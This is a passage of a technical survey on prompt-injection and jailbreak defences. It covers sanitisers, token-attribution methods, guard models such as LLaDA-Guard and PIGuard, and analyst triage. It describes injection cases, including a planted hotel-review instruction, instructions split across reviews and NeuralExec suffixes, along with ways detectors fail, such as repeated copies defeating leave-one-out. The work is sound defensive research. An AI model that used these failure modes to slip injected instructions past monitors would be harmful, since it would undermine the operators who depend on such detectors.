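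The full system let at most 1.9% of the AlpacaFarm attacks succeed on Llama 3 8B, and at most 2.4% when attackers tried to evade it. It took between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds per prompt on average. On BIPIA, a benchmark with emails, questions, news and code, 4.75% of attacks succeeded on average. The system did worst on code, where 15.0% of attacks succeeded and the model carried out the user's task only 44.7% of the time.

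SONAR removes at least one sentence from any text that has more than one, so it also damages clean text. Across five models, the share of clean prompts where the model carried out the user's task fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Datta and colleagues report a mean loss of 4.3 points, although their five figures average 4.1. Both numbers probably understate the damage, because this measure doesn't check whether the answer is correct. For example, if SONAR deletes one sentence from a two-sentence text, the model can still attempt a summary, but without half of the content.

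Datta and colleagues also report that PromptLocate did much worse on BIPIA than on other benchmarks. They say its detector had trained heavily on data from Open-Prompt-Injection, the benchmark with the seven language tasks, but Jia and colleagues say they used its tasks only to choose the segmentation threshold and trained the detector on a different collection. Whatever the cause, the drop is another sign that results from one benchmark don't carry over reliably to others.

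### What a missed or extra token does to the task

A missed token often does no harm, because an incomplete instruction tends not to work. On the Slack tasks, PromptLocate left 27% of the injected words in place, but the attacker's success still fell from 0.92 to 0.05. Whether an attack still works depends on which words remain. If a sanitiser removed "please tell every reader to" from the hotel page and left "visit this website", the summary might still include the link.

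Leftover text can also interfere with the user's task even when the model doesn't follow the attacker's instruction. Leftover injected data spoiled many of Rennervate's grammar corrections. Datta and colleagues describe a similar problem with injections that include a claim that the task is already complete. If SONAR removes the attacker's instruction but leaves that claim, the model may treat the task as finished and not do what the user asked.

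Removing too much text is a problem mainly when every word matters. PISanitizer did not lower scores for summaries of government reports, which were 0.34 on clean text and at least 0.34 after an attack and sanitisation. Code completion scores fell from 0.42 to between 0.35 and 0.40, even though almost none of the attacks succeeded. Geng and colleagues suspect that the sanitiser occasionally removed a few tokens of real code. In prose, deleting "not" from "the pool is not open" would be just as damaging, and the user would have no reason to suspect that the summary was wrong.

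The size of the unit affects which of these errors is more common. Token labels allow the smallest cuts, but they take a lot of work to produce and can leave fragments of an injection behind. Removing whole segments or sentences is less likely to leave half a phrase, but each mistake deletes more legitimate text. Methods that use these larger units also need a smaller amount of specialised training data. Jia and colleagues added 1,000 labelled segments to an existing detector's training set, and SONAR used no labelled injections, while Rennervate, which works on tokens, trained on 100,000 texts.

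When a document has natural divisions, removing a whole division can be the safest choice. On the hotel page, the application could delete the entire review that contains the planted sentence. This leaves no fragments behind, and the summary loses only the opinion of someone who was trying to manipulate the assistant. Jia and colleagues recommend this for reviews and comments, but they warn against judging each one separately, since an attacker can spread an instruction over several. Removing whole divisions would work badly for a contract or a program, where the deleted clause or function might be essential.

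Operators also have to decide whether to use a sanitised text at all, since some of the injection may remain. That risk may be acceptable when summarising hotel reviews. For an agent that can send money, even a 1% success rate for attacks could be too high if an attacker can try hundreds of times.

None of these methods will find an attack that contains no instruction. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an attacker adds a complaint about the storyline to a review that begins "I like this book". The complaint may change a model's verdict from positive to negative, but any reviewer might write such a sentence. A localisation method cannot distinguish it from the rest of the review, so the operator would need other evidence, such as who wrote it.

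## Which words drove the verdict, and can the answer be trusted?

A guard model that flags the hotel page may return only the word "unsafe", which doesn't tell an analyst whether the planted sentence or a guest's advice to ignore the breakfast triggered the verdict. Attribution methods address this by giving every token a score for its part in the verdict. They work on almost any detector, but different methods measure different things and can give conflicting scores for the same verdict.

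An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the detector relied on, even if it looks absurd, as when the detector really did react to a comma. An unfaithful attribution is worse when it looks sensible, because the analyst then has no reason to check it.

### Four ways to score words after the verdict

Attention weights are the cheapest source. The simplest attribution for token $i$ is the average weight it receives, over all $H$ heads in all $L$ layers, when the guard model writes its verdict:

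$$A_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(l,h)}$$

Attention shows which words the model drew information from, but not how that information affected the verdict. A word that made the prompt look safe can get as much attention as one that made it look dangerous.

Gradients measure how sensitive the detector's score $S$ is to each token. If $e_i$ is the token's embedding, a common attribution is the length of the gradient:

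$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} S \rVert_2$$

A large gradient length means that a tiny change to the word's embedding would change the score a lot. Because a length has no sign, it can't separate words that raise the score from words that lower it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed value, but that value still describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping one word for another changes the embedding by much more.

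The leave-one-out method removes or masks one token at a time and runs the detector again:

$$\Delta_i = S(x) - S(x_{-i})$$

Suppose a detector gives the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" a score of 0.30. If the score falls to 0.05 without "kill", that word gets +0.25. If it rises to 0.60 without "process", that word gets −0.30, because it was making the question look safer. Deleting words produces broken sentences, so odd grammar may cause part of the change in score.

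Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. The method adds the tokens to an empty text one by one, records how much the score changes when token $i$ arrives, and averages this over every possible order. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ tokens and $R$ for those already present, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[S(R \cup \{i\}) - S(R)\big]$$

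The values add up to the difference between the score of the full text and the score of the empty one. Computing them exactly takes an enormous number of model runs, so researchers sample a few random orders instead.

| Method | Model runs for $n$ tokens | For the 2,000-token hotel page |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1, plus 1 backward pass | 1, plus 1 backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 2,001 |
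| Shapley, exact | $2^n$ | about $10^{602}$ |
| Shapley, 10 random orders | about $10n$ | about 20,000 |

Scoring larger units requires fewer runs. If the analyst divides the page into 20 passages of 100 tokens, leave-one-out needs 21 runs and exact Shapley values need about a million.

### When two words cover for each other

On a harmless hotel page, one guest might tell readers to ignore the breakfast and another might tell them to disregard the minibar prices. A crude classifier scores the page 0.9 if it contains "ignore", "disregard" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either word leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives both words zero. Every other word gets zero too, so the analyst sees a confident alarm but no word that explains it.

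Shapley values identify both words, giving "ignore" and "disregard" 0.4 each. Each word is added before the other in half of the orders, where it raises the score by 0.8, and after the other in the rest, where it changes nothing. A third approach is to keep one word, drop everything else, and measure how far the score rises above that of an empty text. The table also includes a second classifier, which reaches 0.9 only if both words are present.

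| Method | Either word suffices | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Keep only one | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Shapley values identify the words in both cases here, but the values are the same in both columns. The analyst therefore can't use them to determine whether deleting "ignore" would stop the detector from flagging the page, which it would in the second case but not in the first. Removing tokens in pairs would distinguish the two cases, but it would take nearly two million runs for the whole page, or 45 if the analyst tests only the ten most suspicious tokens.

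Gradients can fail to identify the words behind a verdict when an input contains two triggers. If the triggers push the detector's raw score far past its threshold, the output probability is close to 1, and a small change to either trigger barely moves it. Computing the gradient on the raw score, before it is converted into a probability, helps unless an earlier part of the network has the same flat response.

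Attackers can easily create this situation by planting the same instruction more than once. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in each of 300 long documents from three datasets. The average document length was between about 10,600 and 18,400 words, depending on the dataset. They cut each document into 100-word passages and used several methods to identify the five that contributed most to the wrong answer from Llama 3.1 8B.

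| Method | Share of named passages that were planted | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.21–0.25 | 2–3 |
| Leave one passage out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Keep only one passage | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |

Leave-one-out did badly for the reason the hotel example suggests. Whenever it removed one copy of the instruction, four others remained. It would probably have done much better with a single copy, so the test doesn't show that the method is useless.

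TracLLM reduces the computation needed for Shapley values. It splits the passages into a few groups, scores the groups, discards the weaker ones, halves the rest and repeats until single passages remain. For 200 passages and five random orders, this takes roughly 300 model runs instead of 1,000. It also averages only the largest fifth of the changes recorded for each group, and takes the highest score from several attribution methods.

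In the test above, keeping one passage at a time was just as accurate as the Shapley-based search and about 100 times faster. But it can't work when two passages are harmful only in combination, for instance if one states Bob's favourite phrase and another contains an instruction to print it. A Shapley-based search is worth the extra time in such cases.

### Tracing an answer back through attention

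Later in 2025, several of the same researchers returned to attention in *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Their method starts with the average attention between a passage and the model's answer, and corrects two faults in that measure.

First, attention concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, while the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the highest-weighted tokens in each passage. Second, attention is divided when several passages would each produce the same answer. The weights in a head add up to 1, so if a head scores $m$ tokens identically, each gets at most $1/m$. AttnTrace repeatedly draws a random subset of the passages, so that fewer of these passages share the attention, and averages the results.

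The researchers added five false documents per question to HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Of the passages AttnTrace identified, 95% were planted, compared with 80% for TracLLM. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds, while TracLLM took more than 100. Wang and colleagues also used AttnTrace to select the most influential passages of a long document and passed only those to a detector such as DataSentinel. They report that this was more accurate than running the detector on the whole document.

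Both methods start with an answer that someone already knows is wrong. This makes their task easier than the one Jia and colleagues studied, where the model sometimes ignored the injection and they found attribution to be a poor guide to injected text. Both methods also return a fixed number of passages, so they flag five even in a clean document. If the wrong answer came from a commercial model whose attention weights are unavailable, the defender has to feed the answer to an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The attribution then describes how the open model connects the document to the answer, which may differ from how the commercial model produced it.

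### A guard model built for token evidence

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present, reaches its verdict in a way that makes leave-one-out more natural. An ordinary guard reads the text and predicts a label. LLaDA-Guard takes each label in turn and measures how well it explains the text:

$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

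A prompt with a log-likelihood of −52 under "unsafe" and −55 under "safe" has an $s$ of 3. With equal prior odds, the probability of "unsafe" is 95%.

The underlying model, LLaDA 8B, is a masked diffusion model. It learned to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, instead of always predicting the next one. It can't compute the two likelihoods exactly, so the guard hides a random 15% of the tokens, checks how much probability the model gives to the true ones, and scales up the result. It does this three times for each label $y$. If $M_k$ is the set of tokens hidden in round $k$, the estimate is

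$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{n}{|M_k|}\sum_{i \in M_k}\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens}, y)$$

To explain a verdict, Lek and colleagues recompute $s$ with one token masked throughout and record the drop. If masking one word takes $s$ from 3 to −0.5, that word scores 3.5. The model was trained on masked text, so masking a word is less likely to distort its output than deleting a word would be to distort an ordinary guard's. Evidence also adds up in $s$, so masking either of two unrelated trigger words should lower it. But when two words nearly always occur together, such as "credit" and "card", masking only one could have little effect. Each computation of $s$ takes six model runs at the default settings, so a 40-token prompt takes 246, including six for the unmasked prompt.

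One test in the paper shows why an attribution can be faithful and still surprise the analyst. The test placed a harmful cue at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard stayed near its best F1 wherever the cue was, but several guards that read from left to right did much worse when the cue came early in a long prompt. For those guards, a faithful attribution can give the same phrase a high score in one position and a low score in another.

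In the other test, the guards judged the same safe response after a safe prompt and after an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts on the response rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for two guards with separate templates for prompts and responses. When the prompt caused the verdict, a faithful attribution has to highlight words in the prompt, even though the analyst asked about the response.

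### Testing the scores by rewriting

Lek and colleagues tested the token scores by using them to repair unsafe prompts. A localiser ranked the tokens, LLaDA-Guard replaced the top ones with words that fit the label "safe", and Qwen3Guard 8B judged the result. This continued until the judge accepted the prompt or the replacement budget ran out. The table shows the share of prompts the judge accepted, averaged over three datasets.

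| Source of the ranking | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, masking | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, attention | 14.1% | 48.1% |

The headline figure of 60.7% is doubtful, because the paper's rates for the three datasets (99.0%, 55.0% and 17.0%) average 57.0%. The other averages in the table match their dataset rates. Masking is ahead with either figure, and its lead is clearest at the smallest budget, where choosing the right tokens matters most.

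The result is stronger evidence for masking than for LLaDA-Guard itself. When attention replaced masking, LLaDA-Guard led WildGuard by less than one percentage point at the largest budget. The study didn't test the other guards with a leave-one-out localiser, so it doesn't show how they would have done with one. LLaDA-Guard also wrote the replacements, which may have favoured the tokens it had picked.

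A more basic problem is that the judge, Qwen3Guard, was another guard model. No human had marked the harmful words, so the test measures how often Qwen3Guard classified the edited prompts as safe, not whether the edits changed the right words. An edit can pass by changing the subject. In one published example, a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. The new prompt is safe, but it isn't a repaired version of the old one, which may have been a joke. Lek and colleagues call the rewriting experiment a proof of concept.

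Qwen3Guard 8B was both the judge and one of the localisers, so the experiment shows how well its attention identified the words behind its own verdicts. LLaDA-Guard's masking scores identified them better. At the smallest budget, replacing the words LLaDA-Guard chose by masking changed Qwen3Guard's verdict 37.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the words Qwen3Guard attended to most.

### Which words made a jailbreak succeed?

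An analyst may also want to explain the behaviour of the protected model. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, look for the words in a prompt that make a model willing to comply. Successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, so they compute the probability that it would answer "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The score of each token is the length of the gradient of that log-probability:

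$$\text{influence}_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} \log P(\text{agreeable phrase} \mid x) \rVert_2$$

The method then shrinks the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens by a constant factor before the model answers, which weakens those words without deleting them. It needs only one extra query. Hu, Chen and Ho report that the method defended Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, against six kinds of jailbreak while keeping their answers to ordinary questions useful. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the same score to retrieved documents to find the false answers that an attacker planted there.

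The highlighting always selects a fixed share of the tokens, so even a clean question gets highlights. It uses the length of each gradient, which has no sign, so it can include words that were pushing the model towards refusal. A successful defence doesn't prove that the highlighted words caused the jailbreak, since many disturbances can stop a jailbreak.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, show that jailbreaks are fragile. They added noise to the embeddings of successful jailbreak prompts and could always find some noise that restored the refusal. For harmless prompts, even an exhaustive search found no noise that triggered a refusal. They compared noise on the three most harmful words, on key words of a fictional story, on random tokens and on the last token. Noise on the last token worked best, and they conclude that a few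 isolated keywords don't explain a jailbreak's success. The experiment is better evidence about where a defender can intervene than about what causes a jailbreak to succeed, because noise on a token could restore the refusal even if that token didn't cause the success.

LOCA, a method by Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looks for the smallest internal change that restores refusal. It compares a jailbreak with the plain request behind it, which the model refused. At a chosen layer, it picks one token and one concept, meaning a direction in the model's activations that researchers can try to interpret, and sets the jailbreak's value for that concept to the value from the plain request. To avoid testing every combination, it estimates the effect of each change from a gradient:

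$$d(i, v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\big)\,\big((h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $h'_i$ is the matching activation from the plain request, and $v$ is the concept. $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities for its first output token are from those after the plain request. LOCA makes the change with the most negative $d$, recalculates everything and repeats. Recalculating guards against missing words that can substitute for each other, because each new estimate accounts for the earlier changes.

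On Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight such changes were enough on average to restore refusal, while two earlier methods generally failed even after 20. In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. In middle layers, it mostly changed punctuation and the fixed template tokens that follow the request. The information that determines refusal apparently starts in the words and then moves to positions that carry no meaning of their own. An attribution from a middle layer might therefore highlight a comma and the end of the template, which would describe that layer correctly but wouldn't show an analyst which words mattered.

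LOCA has the advantage of testing its explanation by intervention, but its main test of refusal is only whether the first output token matches. Kumar and Ahuja also used an automated grader on some of the Llama examples and acknowledge that the first token is sometimes misleading. The meaning of the changes is also uncertain. In one early-layer example, the fifth and last change strengthened a concept that normally responds to harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that concept.

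### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an added attention layer. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a text word by word. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, so a heatmap could have highlighted other words for the same verdict.

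Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand for one input reveals little about the model that produced them. They instead trained alternative networks to make similar predictions with different attention. When they used each set of weights to guide a simpler classifier, the original weights helped more than the alternatives, so the original weights carried information about the task. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

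The experiments don't carry over to guard models because they used networks with a single attention layer. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and its later layers attend to positions that already contain information from other words. That makes raw attention harder to interpret, and the Qwen3Guard result above is consistent with this. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply has held up in a different form. AttnTrace and Rennervate, the detector that Zhong and colleagues trained on attention patterns, both get good results from attention after selecting or learning which weights to use. Their developers checked the output against text they had planted, so they didn't need to assume that attention is an explanation.

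### What to do when methods disagree

Disagreement is common well beyond attention. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared popular attribution methods on the same predictions. One of their measures is the overlap between the $k$ highest-ranked features of two methods:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

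If two methods each select five words and two of those words are the same, their agreement is 0.4. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists the researchers consulted tended to choose between them by habit or rule of thumb.

One reply is that the methods measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a word, and keeping only one word measures what that word does alone, so opposite scores can both be correct, as in the table for "ignore" and "disregard". Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either, since leave-one-out and gradients can miss the same pair of triggers. The general finding also holds for large language models. In the TracLLM test, the share of named passages that were planted ranged from 0.05 to 0.98, depending on the method.

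Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that using certain attribution scores to infer how a model responds to changes in its input may be no better than random guessing. The result holds for sufficiently flexible classes of model, including neural networks. It applies to methods with two attractive properties: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Shapley values have both properties.

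The two hotel classifiers illustrate the difficulty, because both give "ignore" a Shapley value of 0.4 but respond differently to its removal. Guard models are neural networks, so the theorems apply to Shapley values computed on them. But the theorems are worst-case results, and the values for a particular guard may still be better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and running the model to answer it. An analyst who wants to know whether the page would pass without "ignore" can delete the word and check the new verdict.

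### Planting a cause and looking for it

The most direct test of an attribution method uses a classifier for which researchers already know which tokens determine the predictions. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Bastings and colleagues created such classifiers by adding artificial tokens to training texts so that one token, or a combination, determined the correct label. After checking that the classifier had learned the shortcut, they tested whether attribution methods ranked those tokens highest.

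Some popular methods failed even on simple shortcuts, and the results depended on the model, the kind of shortcut and details of the method. The plain gradient length, which many researchers had considered too simple, worked very well on BERT, a language model from 2018, but a gradient method did worst in the TracLLM test. The two studies differ greatly. Bastings and colleagues explained the label of a text, while Wang and colleagues explained an answer generated from a document of thousands of words and added up gradients over whole passages. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to choose a method for a guard model just because it worked well on BERT.

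If a method misses a planted shortcut, where the cause is as simple as a single token, there is little reason to trust it on harder cases. A method that finds the shortcut may still fail on those cases. The usual objection to planted shortcuts is that they are too easy, because the real causes of a guard's verdict may be spread over a whole paragraph, and a method that finds one odd token may not find them.

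An operator could run the same test on a guard model by fine-tuning a copy so that a nonsense word always produces "unsafe", then placing the word at various positions in clean prompts. Putting two such words in the same prompt would also expose the weakness of leave-one-out, because either word alone is enough to produce the verdict. Success would validate the method on the copy, but not any particular explanation of the original model's verdicts.

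To check a single verdict, the analyst can remove the five highest-ranked tokens and rerun the guard, then do the same with five random tokens, perhaps 20 times, and compare the changes in score. This takes 21 extra runs. If the random removals lower the score just as much, the analyst has learned nothing about that verdict from the ranking. If only removing the ranked tokens lowers the score, the guard did depend on them, although the analyst may still misread the colours.

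## What do analysts gain from seeing where the suspicion lies?

Suppose a detector gives the hotel page a score of 0.93 and the operator's system holds the page for a human analyst. The analyst has to decide whether the alarm is real, find out who planted the text, get the page back into use, look for copies elsewhere and, if the alarm was false, correct the detector. If the detector also marks the suspicious span, and the mark is in roughly the right place, it can save the analyst work at every step.

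### Deciding whether the alarm is real

An analyst who is given only a score has to read the whole hotel page, which is about 1,500 words and takes a little over six minutes at 240 words a minute. Reading just the flagged run and some text around it, say 100 tokens in all, takes about 20 seconds. The time saved adds up because most alarms may be false. At Rennervate's error rates, 100,000 texts with 100 injections among them would produce about 939 alarms. Reading every flagged text in full would take roughly 98 hours if each were as long as the hotel page, while reading only the flagged passages and their surrounding text would take about 5 hours.

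Security teams already have more alerts than they can handle. *Survey Perspective* (2025), a review of explainable AI in threat intelligence, describes teams that miss critical threats among low-priority alerts, and tools that produce conflicting or redundant alerts. Knowing which tokens each detector flagged would also help analysts recognize redundant alerts. If two detectors flag the same 20 tokens, they have probably found the same thing, but if they flag different passages, the analyst has both to check.

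These savings depend on the location being right. A detector might highlight "ignore" in a harmless review and miss the planted sentence further down the page, and an analyst who read only the highlighted part would dismiss a real attack. Reading the whole page whenever the flagged passage looks harmless would prevent this, but it would use up most of the saved time, because the flagged passage looks harmless in nearly every false alarm. A faster safeguard is to read the full text for a random sample of the dismissed alarms.

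### Finding the source of the text

A verdict on the hotel page identifies only the page, which may have 30 contributors. A span identifies a review, and the website's records link the review to an account, a time and perhaps other reviews from the same account. (The account may be stolen or invented, so this is the start of an investigation and not the end of one.)

Small errors in position matter more here than when removing text. The flagged run on the hotel page covers 18 tokens of the planted sentence and seven tokens of the next review, so a system that reported every review containing a flagged token would also report an innocent guest. Counting the flagged tokens in each review makes that mistake less likely.

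Jia and colleagues tested this kind of tracing with Amazon reviews of 30 products. For each product, they combined seven clean reviews with three malicious ones, and split a single injected prompt across the three to make a summary describe the product as poor quality. The attack succeeded for 30% of the products with a combination of standard tricks, and for 57% with NeuralExec, a method that optimises the text around the instruction. They then compared three ways of finding the malicious reviews.

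| Method | Clean reviews flagged, standard tricks | Malicious reviews missed, standard tricks | Clean reviews flagged, NeuralExec | Malicious reviews missed, NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel on each review | 60% | 69% | 19% | 82% |
| DataSentinel adapted to segments, on each review | 44% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| PromptLocate's search over groups of reviews | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

Checking reviews one at a time did not help identify the malicious ones. Against the standard tricks, the original DataSentinel flagged 60% of the clean reviews and only 31% of the malicious ones, which is worse than choosing at random. An analyst relying on it would have wrongly blamed about 126 of the 210 clean reviews in the test, compared with about two using the group search.

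Every product in the test was under attack, and the three malicious reviews were always next to each other. The test therefore didn't measure how many innocent reviewers the method would label as attackers on a page that a detector had flagged by mistake, or how well it would find fragments scattered among 30 reviews.

### Restoring the page and finding copies

A span makes sanitisation possible and lets the analyst check the proposed deletion before the page goes back into use. If the software proposes to delete tokens 1,243 to 1,267, the analyst can see that this would leave the first two words of the planted sentence and remove the opening of the next review, and can correct both ends by hand. Checking every page this way takes too long, but it may be worthwhile for a contract or a medical record.

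The analyst also needs something to search for, because the same attacker may have planted the sentence on other pages. Searching for "ignore" would return too many harmless results, and searching for the whole page would probably return only the page itself. The first ten flagged tokens are a better query, because they are all part of the planted sentence and would find every verbatim copy. The last seven flagged tokens belong to another review, so an exact search that included them would miss any copy followed by different text. Searching for the words is safer than searching for the model's token numbers, because a tokeniser can split the same words differently depending on the text before them.

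Attackers can defeat an exact search by rewording the sentence. But the attacker on the hotel page wants readers to visit a certain website, so its address has to appear in some form. The flagged span shows the analyst which of the page's many links is suspicious. An optimised suffix is easier to search for because nobody would type it by accident. Finding it in a second logged prompt is strong evidence that the two prompts share a source, although running the optimisation again would produce a different suffix.

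### Detectors that react to single words

When a detector wrongly flags the clean page where a guest advises others to ignore the breakfast, a single label for all 2,000 tokens doesn't show which words caused the false alarm. Token scores narrow the search. If only "ignore" has a high score, the analyst can replace it with "skip" and run the detector again. A fall from 0.93 to 0.10 would show that the word had triggered the alarm, since the advice hasn't changed.

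In the ACL conference paper *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this fault over-defence and present a guard model intended to avoid it. They also built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The details below come from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that uses a different name for the model.

To find the trigger words, the researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the injections. Three people with security expertise and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed words that didn't belong. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand.

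The table shows how many of these prompts each detector correctly passed. The last column gives the average share of attacks each detector caught in two other collections.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 76.1% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
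| Lakera Guard | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 91.2% | 89.4% | 81.4% | 77.4% |

These versions date from 2024, and Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2. Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%, although Li and Liu compare scores below 60% with random guessing. Llama Guard 3 came close to 100% because it rarely raised an alarm, and it also missed most of the attacks in other tests.

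The three lowest scores aren't good evidence about trigger words either, because those detectors also flagged many ordinary prompts. In one collection of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard passed only 6.7%, and Deepset and Fmops passed 51% each. ProtectAI's detector gives clearer evidence. It passed 75% and 97% of the harmless prompts in two ordinary collections and 76% of harmless prompts with one trigger word, but fewer than half of those with two or three.

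Even this drop may have other causes, since the subjects of the prompts changed along with the number of trigger words. Everyday questions made up 58 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rose from 16 to 41. Replacing the trigger words in the same prompts with harmless synonyms, as the analyst did with "ignore" and "skip", would separate the two effects.

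Li and Liu also give the example of a user asking whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI's detector concentrates its attention on "ignore" and classifies the question as an injection, while PIGuard spreads its attention over the sentence and lets it through. Attention alone doesn't prove that the word caused the alarm, but it suggests which word to try replacing first.

### Removing the bias

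The researchers searched for such words systematically by training a first version of their model and then giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an injection, so any token that the model flags reveals a bias. At 15 milliseconds per run, testing a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take about half an hour. The check can't find biases that depend on a combination of words, such as "previous" followed by "instructions".

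GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless prompts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and the researchers retrained the model from scratch with these prompts included. The number of added prompts made a large difference.

| Harmless prompts added | NotInject prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 71.1% |

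Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average score. The method compared well with an existing technique for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts, which passed 86.7% of NotInject but caught only 65.5% of attacks. They had to retrain the model from scratch because fine-tuning the first version with the new prompts raised its NotInject score only to 68.1%.

The improvement is probably smaller outside NotInject. The same model wrote the test prompts and the added training prompts from the same instructions, so the two sets probably have a similar style. The researchers also seem to have chosen the number of added prompts using the test results. On a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, the added training raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.2%, a much smaller gain, though there was less room for improvement.

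An analyst's reports of false alarms could supply better training examples, because they come from real traffic. If "ignore" has the highest score in 40 of a week's 100 false alarms, the developer knows to collect harmless sentences that contain it. True alarms are also useful, because once the analyst has marked the planted sentence, the page with it and the page without it form a matched pair. This pair is much more informative than a label on 2,000 tokens, because both versions have the hotel's writing style, subject and approximate length, so only the planted sentence can explain the difference in labels.

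Context matters in training too. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a guard model on attacks and harmless prompts they had generated to suit particular applications. They report that the model greatly reduced missed attacks and false alarms on their own test sets and did well on outside benchmarks.

### What detectors return

A detector that returns only a label offers few of these benefits. Mozilla.ai's documentation describes *PIGuard* as a binary classifier that reports whether a prompt is an injection attempt. The researchers used single tokens to find the model's biases, but the finished model gives one answer for the whole text. Li and Liu write that Meta's Prompt Guard and Lakera Guard also label an entire input benign or malicious.

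A category such as "indirect injection" or "jailbreak" is more useful than a plain alarm because the analyst then knows what kind of text to look for, though not where to look on a long page. Software can highlight the suspected passage, link it to a contributor or remove it only if the detector returns a position, such as the passage's first and last character. Operators who need positions can check a product's response format before buying it.

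An analyst can recover some of this information with the leave-one-out method, which takes 41 runs for a 40-token prompt. At the speeds Li and Liu measured, those runs take about 0.6 seconds for PIGuard on their own hardware and 29 seconds for Lakera Guard, at 0.7 seconds per request. If the service returns only a label, the method works only when removing a single word changes the label, and it can't measure how close a clean prompt came to the threshold.

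Li and Liu trained PIGuard on inputs of up to 512 tokens, so the 2,000-token hotel page would have to be split into at least four pieces. The piece that triggers an alarm shows roughly where the instruction is, but an instruction split between two pieces might not trigger an alarm.

### Do highlights make people more accurate?

The experiments described here tested people on related tasks, such as spotting generated text or fake reviews, and none used prompt attacks. Hu and colleagues present their heatmap as an aid to understanding, but they report accuracy only for the detector, not for people reading the heatmap. The benefit to someone reviewing a flagged prompt is therefore an inference.

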